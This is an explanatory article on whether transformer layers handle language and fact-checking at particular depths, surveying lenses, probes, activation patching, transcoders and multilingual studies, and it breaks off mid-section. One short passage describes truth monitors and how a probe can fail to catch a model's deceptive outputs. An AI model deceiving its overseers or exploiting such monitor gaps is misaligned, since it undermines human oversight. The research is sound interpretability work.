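# Do transformers process languages and facts at specific depths?

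## What does it mean for a transformer to do something at a particular depth?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. The text passes through a stack of processing steps called layers, usually a few dozen. Researchers have often reported that particular jobs, such as translating or telling true statements from false ones, happen at particular depths in the stack. These reports come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Most of them concern open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and take apart) with 1 to 14 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot inspect the largest commercial models in this way.

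### A prompt's way through the layers

For example, a competent model continues the prompt "Français: fleur, English:" with "flower". Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used prompts of this type in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, with four solved examples before the word to translate so that the task was obvious.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split text, but suppose this one splits our prompt into the seven tokens "Fran", "çais", ":", "fleur", ",", "English" and ":". The model has a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The smallest version of Meta's Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers in each embedding. Our prompt enters the first layer as seven vectors, one per token position, and leaves the last layer as seven vectors of the same length.

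What happens in between is addition. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. At any one position:

> vector after layer 10 = vector after layer 9 + attention output of layer 10 + MLP output of layer 10

(Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and after any layer it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. The paper also concludes that information added by one layer stays in the stream until a later layer actively removes it, which matters a great deal for questions about depth.

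Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel. To update a position, a head computes a "query" vector for that position, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that position and every earlier one. It scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. A head at the final colon of our prompt might put 90% of its weight on "fleur" and so copy something about that word to the end of the prompt.

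The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, which usually makes it several times longer, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds what to add to the residual stream when a pattern appears. A layer's attention heads and MLP often have to work together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Golden Gate Bridge", where a head has to bring "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge" before an MLP there can combine them into the name of a particular bridge.

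After the last layer, the output head multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "flower" gets the highest probability.

The output head does this separately for each position, and training has fitted the final vector at each position to predict the next token. The vector above "fleur" therefore predicts a comma, and only the vector above the last colon predicts the answer. Attention heads cannot draw on later positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, which is why so many studies examine only that position. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give the same reason for examining the final full stop of a statement when they look for signs of its truth.

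A head in layer 6 can read only what the other positions hold at that layer. If the meaning of "fleur" forms at its own token in layer 10, no head in layer 6 can carry it to the end of the prompt, and an experiment that examines only the last colon's position will detect the meaning some layers after it formed. A claim about depth is therefore always about a particular position too, even if the position isn't stated. In a 34-layer model, our seven-token prompt produces 238 residual-stream vectors, and a typical experiment examines or changes one of them at a time.

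### Comparing models of different heights

Llama-2 comes in versions with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Layer 16 is halfway up the smallest and a fifth of the way up the largest, so raw layer numbers are little use for comparing them. Researchers usually use relative depth instead, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers in the model. Layer 16 of a 34-layer model, for example, has a relative depth of 0.47.

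Papers differ slightly in how they convert a layer number to a relative depth. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) counts layers from 0 and divides by the number of the last layer, so the first layer is at 0 and the last is at 1. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) also divides by the highest layer number. The choice of convention rarely shifts a figure by more than about one layer, but it can explain small disagreements between papers.

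There is some support for comparing models by relative depth. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, argue that different models put a text through much the same sequence of internal representations, "stretched and squeezed" to fit the number of layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) similarly concludes that a deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The resemblance is only overall, however, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* warns that two layers at the same relative depth need not perform the same computation.

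### The two claims

The first claim is that early layers convert input in any language into a shared form, middle layers work in that form, and late layers convert the result into words of the output language. When a model translates "fleur" into English, for example, the early layers would convert the word into a representation of a flower that isn't specific to French, and the late layers would convert the result into "flower". *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) distinguishes between the content of the output and its language, both of which a model has to determine. In the simplest version of the claim, the model determines the language near the final layers.

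Its proponents disagree about what the shared form is. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), an early statement, proposes that the model understands the question, solves the task in English and then answers in the original language. Wendler and colleagues instead describe an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) calls the middle stage language-neutral, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), in summarizing earlier work, mentions only an "intermediate" shared space. Evidence for one of these hypotheses isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

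The second claim is that a model's internal state registers, at some characteristic depth, whether a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes the usual form of the finding, which is that a statement's truth value is linearly readable from the residual stream. This means that a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream vector is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors, called the truth direction. The result is often called the model's verdict. This term doesn't imply that the model holds beliefs, only that some internal difference correlates with truth.

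### Readable, causally effective, computed

Both claims contain the phrase "at layer L", which has at least three meanings.

Information is readable at a layer if an outside tool can extract it from the residual stream there, such as a linear probe (a simple trained classifier) or the logit lens (which applies the model's output head at an intermediate layer). A state is causally effective at a layer if replacing or removing it there changes the model's output. Researchers test this with activation patching and ablation. A layer computes something if its attention heads or MLP produce the information from inputs that did not contain it in that form.

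An invented 30-layer model shows how these can differ. Suppose it handles our prompt as follows. In layer 8, the MLP at the "fleur" position computes the word's meaning and adds it to the residual stream. In layer 14, an attention head copies the meaning to the final colon. In layer 20, the MLP at the colon combines it with the request for English and adds a vector that favours "flower" at the output head. No other layer uses the meaning, and none deletes it.

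Suppose an experimenter inspects this model at four places. At each one, she checks whether a probe can read the meaning, then replaces only that meaning with the meaning of "chien" (dog) and sees whether the answer changes from "flower" to "dog".

| Where she looks | Is the meaning readable? | Does the swap change the answer? | Did this layer compute the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fleur", after layer 8 | yes | yes | yes |
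| "fleur", after layer 16 | yes | no | no |
| final colon, after layer 17 | yes | yes | no |
| final colon, after layer 25 | yes | no | no |

In the second and fourth rows, the meaning is still in the stream because nothing has deleted it, but the only component that would have used it has already run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a probe can succeed on information that no later step uses. In the third row, the meaning has yet to reach the component that will use it, so changing it changes the answer. A careless reader might conclude that the model understands "fleur" at layer 17, although layer 17 plays no part in understanding it.

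The result also depends on what the experimenter swaps. If she had replaced the entire vector at the colon after layer 25, and not just the meaning, the model would have answered "dog", because by then the vector also contains the finished answer. The state at that point causally affects the output, even though layer 25 has computed nothing.

A swap or deletion that has no effect can also mislead. The invented model might have a second head, in layer 19, that fetches the meaning from "fleur" again. If the experimenter deletes the meaning at the colon after layer 17, the second head restores it before layer 20 uses it, and the model still outputs "flower". She might wrongly infer that the model doesn't use the meaning. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that redundant copies and alternative routes can hide a real dependence.

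"Computed" is the hardest of the three meanings to establish, and sometimes there may be no single layer where the computation happens. If layers 5 to 11 each contribute a little to the meaning of "fleur", a probe's accuracy will climb over those layers, and which layer we name will depend on the accuracy threshold we choose.

### Recalling a fact and judging a statement

The second claim also makes it easy to confuse recalling a fact with checking one, since both might loosely be called knowing where the Eiffel Tower is. A model that has the fact recalls it by continuing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When the model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome.", the location is already supplied, and the task is to judge whether it is correct.

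*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) treats generation and verification as abilities that can fail separately. A model fails at generation if it answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, and at verification if it accepts the sentence "The capital of France is London" or rejects the correct one. The paper points to a long-standing distinction in cognitive science between remembering a name and picking it from a list. It also points to a difference in the size of the task, since verification is often a choice between "true" and "false", while generation requires finding the right tokens among the whole vocabulary.

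Recalling a fact and judging a statement also differ in how their depth can be studied. A recalled answer such as "Paris" appears in the output, so one can trace it back through the layers, but a judgement may never appear there. After "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." a model might go on to describe the Colosseum, even if its internal state registers the error. Many truth studies therefore don't prompt the model for a verdict, and instead test whether the vector at the full stop differs between true and false sentences. Recall and judgement also happen at different points in the text, since the model needs "Paris" by the word "in" but can't judge the statement until "Rome". Knowing the depth of one doesn't determine the depth of the other. A model might recall Paris and then compare it with Rome, which would place judgement deeper than recall, but it could also detect the mismatch between "Eiffel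 Tower" and "Rome" without ever producing "Paris".

### What hangs on the answer

The difference between carrying and computing matters in practice when developers want to fix a factual error in a model without retraining all of it. Editing methods such as ROME locate the MLP that appears to store the association and then change its weights. In the invented model, rewriting the weights that handle "fleur" makes sense in layer 8 but is pointless in layer 17. Even a correct location may not be enough, because, as Barez and colleagues note, finding and confirming a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

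A truth monitor is a probe that checks a model as it runs and raises an alarm when the model's internal representation of the truth disagrees with its output. It can work with information that is merely readable, as long as that information is about truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how this condition can fail. If the true answer is also the prescribed answer in every example used to fit the probe, the labels can't show which of the two the probe has learned to track. The probe may then fail on the deceptive cases it was installed to catch.

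Models tend to write badly in low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) use the first claim to separate two possible causes. The model may fail to work out what to say, or it may work that out in the middle layers and then fail to put it into the language the user wants. If the translation fails, one could redesign the last layers or train them separately while leaving the rest alone. If the model fails to work out what to say, they argue, it makes more sense to let it work in a language it handles well and have a separate system translate.

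## How do researchers find the layer at which something happens?

Researchers usually start by checking what information they can read from each layer, because this takes little compute. They run the model once on each prompt, store the residual stream after every layer, and apply a lens or a probe to the stored vectors. Testing whether a state affects the output takes more work, because they have to change the state and rerun the rest of the model for every layer and position they try. Researchers can narrow down where a model computed something by combining several experiments, but no single experiment shows it directly.

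### Lenses

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the output head to an earlier layer's vector:

> logit lens at a layer = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream vector after that layer, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output head, and W is the output head's matrix. The output head's scores are called logits, and softmax converts them into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three words, and the state after layer 15 gave "flower" a logit of 3, "dog" 1 and "fleur" 0, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

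In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, nostalgebraist found that these premature predictions often started as nonsense or shallow guesses and converged on the final prediction well before the last layer. Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-2 as it translated "fleur" into Chinese. The top prediction was the English "flower" at intermediate layers and the correct "花" at the last layer. Researchers still disagree about what the intermediate English prediction means.

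The lens skips all the remaining layers, so it assumes that a middle layer's vector encodes words in the same way as the last layer's, which need not be true. nostalgebraist pointed out that if each layer first rotated its vectors, the model could still perform the same computation, but the lens would output nonsense. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens does fail on several real models. On a sample text, it produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The first layer at which the logit lens shows an answer may therefore be where the model converts the answer to its output format, having computed it in an earlier layer.

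Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

> tuned lens at a layer = softmax(W · norm(A · h + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Training adjusts them on ordinary text until the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens produces sensible predictions at layers of GPT-Neo where the logit lens fails. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions that most influence the lens tend to have a large influence on the model's output.

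However, because a tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, it can make the final answer seem to appear too early. Suppose the state after layer 15 encodes the English "flower" whenever the model is about to output "花". The lens could learn to convert "flower" into "花", and would then show Chinese at layer 15. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

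Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a Jacobian lens, which also multiplies h by a matrix. Instead of training a correction to match the output, they calculate the matrix by measuring how small changes to h affect the last layer's vectors at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens produces a list of words that the state tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. Barez and colleagues note that in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. A concept that first appears in the lens at a relative depth of 0.4 might therefore have been present earlier in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

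### Linear probes

All of these lenses return words from the vocabulary, but a property such as truth may not correspond to any word that the model is about to say. For such properties, researchers train linear probes. They might collect 1,000 true and false statements, run the model on each one, and save the vector at the final full stop after every layer. For each layer, they then fit a separate logistic regression:

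> probability that the statement is true = σ(w · h + c)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the weights w define the truth direction. For example, if h were (1.5, 0.5), w were (2, −1) and c were −0.5, the sum would be 2 and the probability 0.88. The researchers fit w and c on some of the statements and measure accuracy on the rest. In a 30-layer model this gives 30 accuracies, one per layer, which they plot against depth.

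Researchers need to test a linear probe on new statements because, with 4,096 numbers in each vector, it can separate 800 training statements perfectly even if their labels are random. Ferrando and colleagues describe another safeguard, called a control task, in which researchers randomize the dataset and measure how well the probe does. If it does nearly as well as on the real task, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to learn more than anything in the model.

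Even a probe that predicts the labels accurately shows only that they correlate with the state. When a probe performs poorly, the model may still encode the information nonlinearly or at a different position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a common compromise in which researchers rank layers with probes and then test the best candidates by intervention.

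### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two similar prompts with different answers. Let the clean prompt be "Français: fleur, English:" and the corrupted prompt "Français: chien, English:", and assume that each French word is a single token, so that the positions match. The procedure that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe has three runs:

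1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state with the saved clean version.

They recommend scoring each run by its logit difference, which here is the logit of "flower" minus the logit of "dog". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

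> recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

An experimenter repeats the third run for every layer and position. Consider the invented 30-layer model again, in which layer 8 computes the word's meaning, a head in layer 14 copies it to the final colon, and layer 20 turns it into "flower". Let's add a weaker head in layer 17 that copies the meaning a second time. If she patches the whole residual stream vector, the recovery might look like this:

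| Patch applied after layer | At the French word | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 to 13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14 to 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 17 to 19 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The values in the first column stay at 1 until they drop sharply at layer 14, and they reach 0 at layer 17. The values in the second column rise from 0 to 1 over the same layers. Patching the colon after layer 14 recovers only 0.75 because the head in layer 17 still copies some information about "dog" from the unpatched word.

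Neither curve changes at layer 8 or layer 20, the layers that do the computing. A patch at the French word after layer 3 works perfectly because layer 8 hasn't run yet and will compute the meaning of "fleur" from the patched vector. The curves change only where information moves between positions. Patching one position at one layer therefore shows that the needed information is available there, perhaps in raw form, and that later components use it, but not where the information came from. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a state saved at layer N already includes the results of clean computation in all the earlier layers, so patching it in carries over those results too.

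The experimenter can locate the computation more precisely by patching the outputs of individual heads and MLPs. In the invented model, this would identify the MLPs in layers 8 and 20, but also the two heads that only copy. To tell computing from copying, she would have to compare each component's input with its output.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean states into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into the clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give different results. Even when component A is part of the mechanism, restoring it alone has no effect if the answer also requires component B, and corrupting it alone has no effect if B is enough to produce the answer.

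In real models, when researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads that are normally inactive take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 points of logit difference would appear to contribute only 0.6.

The choice of score can change the layer that a study reports. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", Heimersheim and Nanda saw the correct answer's rank jump around layer 15. The answer's probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference had risen only modestly. When scores disagree, they generally trust logit difference most.

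Meng and colleagues used an older variant, causal tracing, in their 2022 work on the ROME editing method. They would add random noise to the embedding of "fleur" rather than replace the word with "chien", then restore clean states to see which ones bring the answer back. This needs no second prompt, but the model never encountered such noisy vectors in training. Zhang and Nanda compared both methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely noticeable when they swapped in a similar subject. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLPs at once, and Zhang and Nanda found that this produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the MLPs' separate effects. Both choices affect how reliably researchers can use causal tracing to locate where models recall facts.

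### Ablation, paths and single directions

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with a specific alternative. Researchers might set an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, then measure how much worse the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a model, but they usually prefer patching to both. In "The Colosseum is in", for example, a component might matter because it carries the landmark, the language of the prompt or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ablation damages all of this information, while patching in the component's output from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

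Researchers can also ablate a single direction, such as one found by a truth probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this does not test necessity, because the model may encode the property along several directions. In that case, a new probe fitted after the ablation can still read the property.

Ordinary patching lets a changed state affect every later component, whereas path patching sends it to only one chosen receiver and gives the others the original state. In the invented model, patching the layer-14 head's output only where it enters the MLP of layer 20 would give a recovery of 0.75, while patching only its direct route to the output head would give 0. The experimenter could then conclude that the layer-14 head supplies information to the MLP but doesn't contribute to the answer directly.

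Researchers sometimes patch only one direction of a state, hoping to change just one property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a state contains two numbers. The first is 1 for "fleur" and −1 for "chien", but no later component uses it. The second is 0 for both words, but increasing it would make the model more likely to output "flower". Patching from "fleur" into "chien" along the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally, changes the "chien" state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model outputs "flower". The direction appears to control the translation, although the first number has no effect on the output and the second is normally the same for both words.

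"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" describes an illusion in which patching a direction in a layer makes that layer seem to matter for a task when it contributes little. The paper gives a real example from an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to a task in which the model has to pick the right name. A direction in that layer nevertheless seemed to encode the names' positions. The paper argues that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion than patches inside an MLP.

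### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its formulas are:

> a = f(E · h + e)
>
> reconstruction of h = D · a + d

The list a gives the strength of each feature, and f is a nonlinear function. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, then work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Like a successful probe, an active feature shows only that its content is readable at that layer.

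A transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features describe a step of processing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

> predicted MLP output at layer 3 = D₁₃ · a₁ + D₂₃ · a₂ + D₃₃ · a₃

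Here a₁ contains the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ determines what they write at layer 3. The aim is to simplify circuits by letting one feature represent several layers in a row that strengthen the same signal.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, and the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original even when their outputs are the same, so they perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects match the circuit they found.

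A cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent the depth of a computation by rewriting a deep circuit with several steps as a sum of shallow ones. Researchers demonstrated this on a small network whose weights they had set by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The trained transcoder reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features became active. Its first-layer features instead formed a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer, which the real network can't produce without its second-layer neuron.

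The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it rises less when an active feature writes to an additional layer than when a new feature activates. With contributions of equal size, one feature writing to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of one writing to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur about four times the penalty.

The same researchers found signs of the problem in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, whereas with single-layer transcoders the contribution accumulated steadily across all the layers.

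This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 or Gemma, and a problem with only 16 possible inputs suits a lookup table unusually well. Still, when a cross-layer transcoder places a step in an early layer, we need an intervention on the model itself to conclude that the model performs the step there. One test is to block what the first layer passes to the second. The behaviour should survive if both layers strengthen the same signal, and fail if the second layer builds on the first.

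### Controls

Every method here produces a curve with a peak, even if nothing special happens at that layer. Some of the most useful controls repeat the experiment with the relevant information missing.

In patching, this means taking the donor state from an unrelated prompt. Suppose the corrupted run gives "flower" a logit of 10 and "dog" 12, and a state from a prompt about tax law lowers "dog" to 10.2 while leaving "flower" unchanged. The logit difference rises from −2 to −0.2, which counts as a recovery of 0.30, even though the donor state has nothing to do with flowers and only disrupted "dog". If the "fleur" state recovers 0.75, we should attribute only about 0.45 to its specific content.

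When researchers add or delete a direction, the control is a random direction of the same size. If adding a supposed truth direction flips 40% of a model's answers and adding random directions of the same size flips 35%, the direction's connection with truth explains very little of the effect. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) compares steering with noise of matched magnitude. *Refit the Probe* compares each deleted direction with 500 random ones from the same layer. If n of the N random directions do at least as much damage, the p-value is (n + 1) / (N + 1), so the lowest possible p-value with 500 random directions is about 0.002.

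Testing many layers also makes it more likely that one of them will score well by luck. Suppose a probe gets 63 of 100 test statements right at layer 17 of a 30-layer model. Guessing would do that well only about 0.6% of the time, so the result would look convincing if layer 17 were the only layer tested. It is weaker evidence if layer 17 was the best of all 30, because the best of 30 guessing probes would get about 60 right on average if the layers were independent.

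A permutation test can account for this if it repeats the whole search. The researcher shuffles the "true" and "false" labels, refits the probe at all 30 layers, and records only the best accuracy, repeating this process 1,000 times. If the best layer reaches 63% in 120 of the shuffled searches, the p-value is 121/1,001, or about 0.12, and the result is no longer impressive. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this approach to compare layers between two models, applying the same shuffle to every layer to preserve the layers' similarity to one another. *Excess Separability* (2026) avoids the correction by using a single overall score chosen in advance.

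Shuffling that ignores depth can also make an overlap look more significant than it is. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines whether the same attention heads matter for two different behaviours. The important heads for both might cluster in the same layers, which would produce some overlap by itself. The paper therefore shuffles heads only within their own layers, and the overlap remains significant in all eight models it tests this way.

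Finally, the reading position shouldn't contain the answer word. Suppose a probe reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." at the word "Rome". If 80% of the statements ending in "Rome" are false, the probe can score 80% on them from the first layer, using the city's name alone. Reading at the full stop helps, but attention can carry the word there too, so each city should also appear equally often in true and false statements. Translation experiments have a similar problem when two languages share a spelling. Wendler and colleagues dropped German, French and Russian words that began with the same token as their English translations, because the lens couldn't have distinguished the two languages.

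## Do the middle layers work in English, in no language, or does it depend on the test?

When a model answers a French question in French, its middle layers might work in English, in French or in a form that belongs to no language. The idea that models work in English spread before anyone had tested it. Wendler and colleagues quote an Estonian news report that describes a chatbot as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment. Their experiments gave the idea its first serious support, but they drew a more cautious conclusion. Later experiments found internal states that are shared across languages and need not be English, and a 2026 comparison of methods suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the measurements.

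### English comes first under the logit lens

Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, is a natural place to look for an English bias because English makes up 89.7% of its training text. Chinese makes up only 0.13%, though that is still 2.6 billion tokens. Wendler and colleagues tested all three sizes of the model (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) on translating a word, repeating a word, and filling the gap in a sentence such as "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball" (a cloze task).

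The Chinese tests used 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so that the logit lens gives the probability of each version directly. Both probabilities were measured at the last position after every layer. In the translation and cloze tasks, neither version had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English version then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while that of the Chinese version grew slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, the English version was more probable than the Chinese one from layer 41 to layer 70, at relative depths of about 0.51 to 0.88.

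Results on the repetition task were less consistent. English still came first for German, French and Russian, but Chinese rose alongside English or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the reason. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The detour through English seems to shrink when the vocabulary has a single token for the non-English word.

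Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because the model was trained on so much English. They think it goes too far to conclude from these curves that Llama-2 translates into English and then from English into Chinese. The lens scores a word by multiplying the state with that word's output vector, so any part of the state at right angles to all the output vectors doesn't affect the scores. In the largest model, they found that until about layer 70 the states were only a fifth as aligned with the output vectors as those vectors are with one another. Most of the state therefore holds something other than the next word in any language.

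An example with a two-number state shows how this could produce the same curves. Suppose the first number measures how strongly the state represents a flower, and the second measures language, with positive values for English and negative ones for Chinese. Let the output vector be (1, 1) for "flower" and (0.6, −1) for "花". A middle layer holds (5, 0), so its language component is zero. The lens gives "flower" a logit of 5 and "花" a logit of 3, so if these were the only two words, "flower" would have a probability of 88%. A late layer then subtracts 3 from the second number. The logits become 2 and 6, and "花" now has a probability of 98%. The lens shows English followed by Chinese, although no layer had a positive language value, which would indicate English.

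Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend a stronger version of the English hypothesis. They looked at open-ended text, where a model writes whole sentences and many continuations are possible, and used four newer models with different training mixtures. Each model generated 720 sentences, and for every word the researchers checked whether its English equivalent appeared in the logit lens. The shares for Mandarin were:

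| Model | Training languages | Words whose English equivalent appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

English appeared less in models trained on more languages. But there were only four models, and they also differ in size and architecture, so we can't attribute the whole trend to the training mixture. Schut and colleagues point out that Mixtral and Llama differ in French and German even though both had plenty of those languages in training.

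English appeared mainly for nouns and verbs. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed the words for water, lake and sun in English, but not grammatical words such as "du" and "le". In Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom appeared in English first. So even on this evidence, the models don't compose a complete English sentence and then translate it.

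The lens can't show whether these English-like states affect what the model writes, so Schut and colleagues also tried steering. They subtracted the model's state for one concept from its state for another, such as "hate" from "love", and added the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's states while it wrote. If love has its own direction, this should make the text mention love more often. They tested 72 target words with vectors from English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and counted an attempt as successful if the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were truly neutral, the vector's source language would make no difference.

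The models process English best, so the advantage may instead arise because English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share. The advantage also doesn't appear in every test. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, made Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text more positive or negative by adding the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad", or between those for the equivalent words in the language of the text. The English vectors worked about as well as the Spanish and Chinese ones.

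Schut and colleagues also blended the states for a fact expressed in two languages. If a state is the sum of a fact and a language, mixing the states for "capital of Canada" in English and Dutch should leave the fact intact and change only the language of the answer. The models still answered accurately, which suggests a shared representation of the fact, but they were more likely to answer in English. Qian and Scherrer also found an English default when they patched sentence translations.

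### Shared between languages, but is it English?

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, replaced internal states instead of only reading them. They gave Llama-2 7B pairs of translation prompts that differed in both the word and the languages. One prompt might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the residual stream vector at the last position of the book prompt into the same layer of the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs, the most likely output depended on the layer:

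| Layer patched | Output | Word comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | lemon prompt | lemon prompt |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian | lemon prompt | book prompt |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian | book prompt | book prompt |

In the middle row, copying the last position of the book prompt at layer 12 changes the output language but not the concept. By that layer, the position holds the request for Italian but not yet the book, so later layers still fetch "lemon" from its position earlier in the lemon prompt. The output language can be transferred at an earlier layer than the concept, so a model can hold one without the other.

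This result leaves two possibilities open. The model might represent the concept separately from its language, and then express it in whichever language the prompt requests. Alternatively, it might hold a specifically French lemon and use a French-to-Chinese process to translate it. To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged states across languages. They took the state at the last token of the word to be translated from prompts that presented the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then put the average in the place of the French word in a French-to-Chinese prompt, at a chosen layer and all later ones. If each state is a concept plus a language part, the average keeps the concept:

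> average state = concept + (German part + Dutch part + Chinese part + Spanish part + Russian part) / 5

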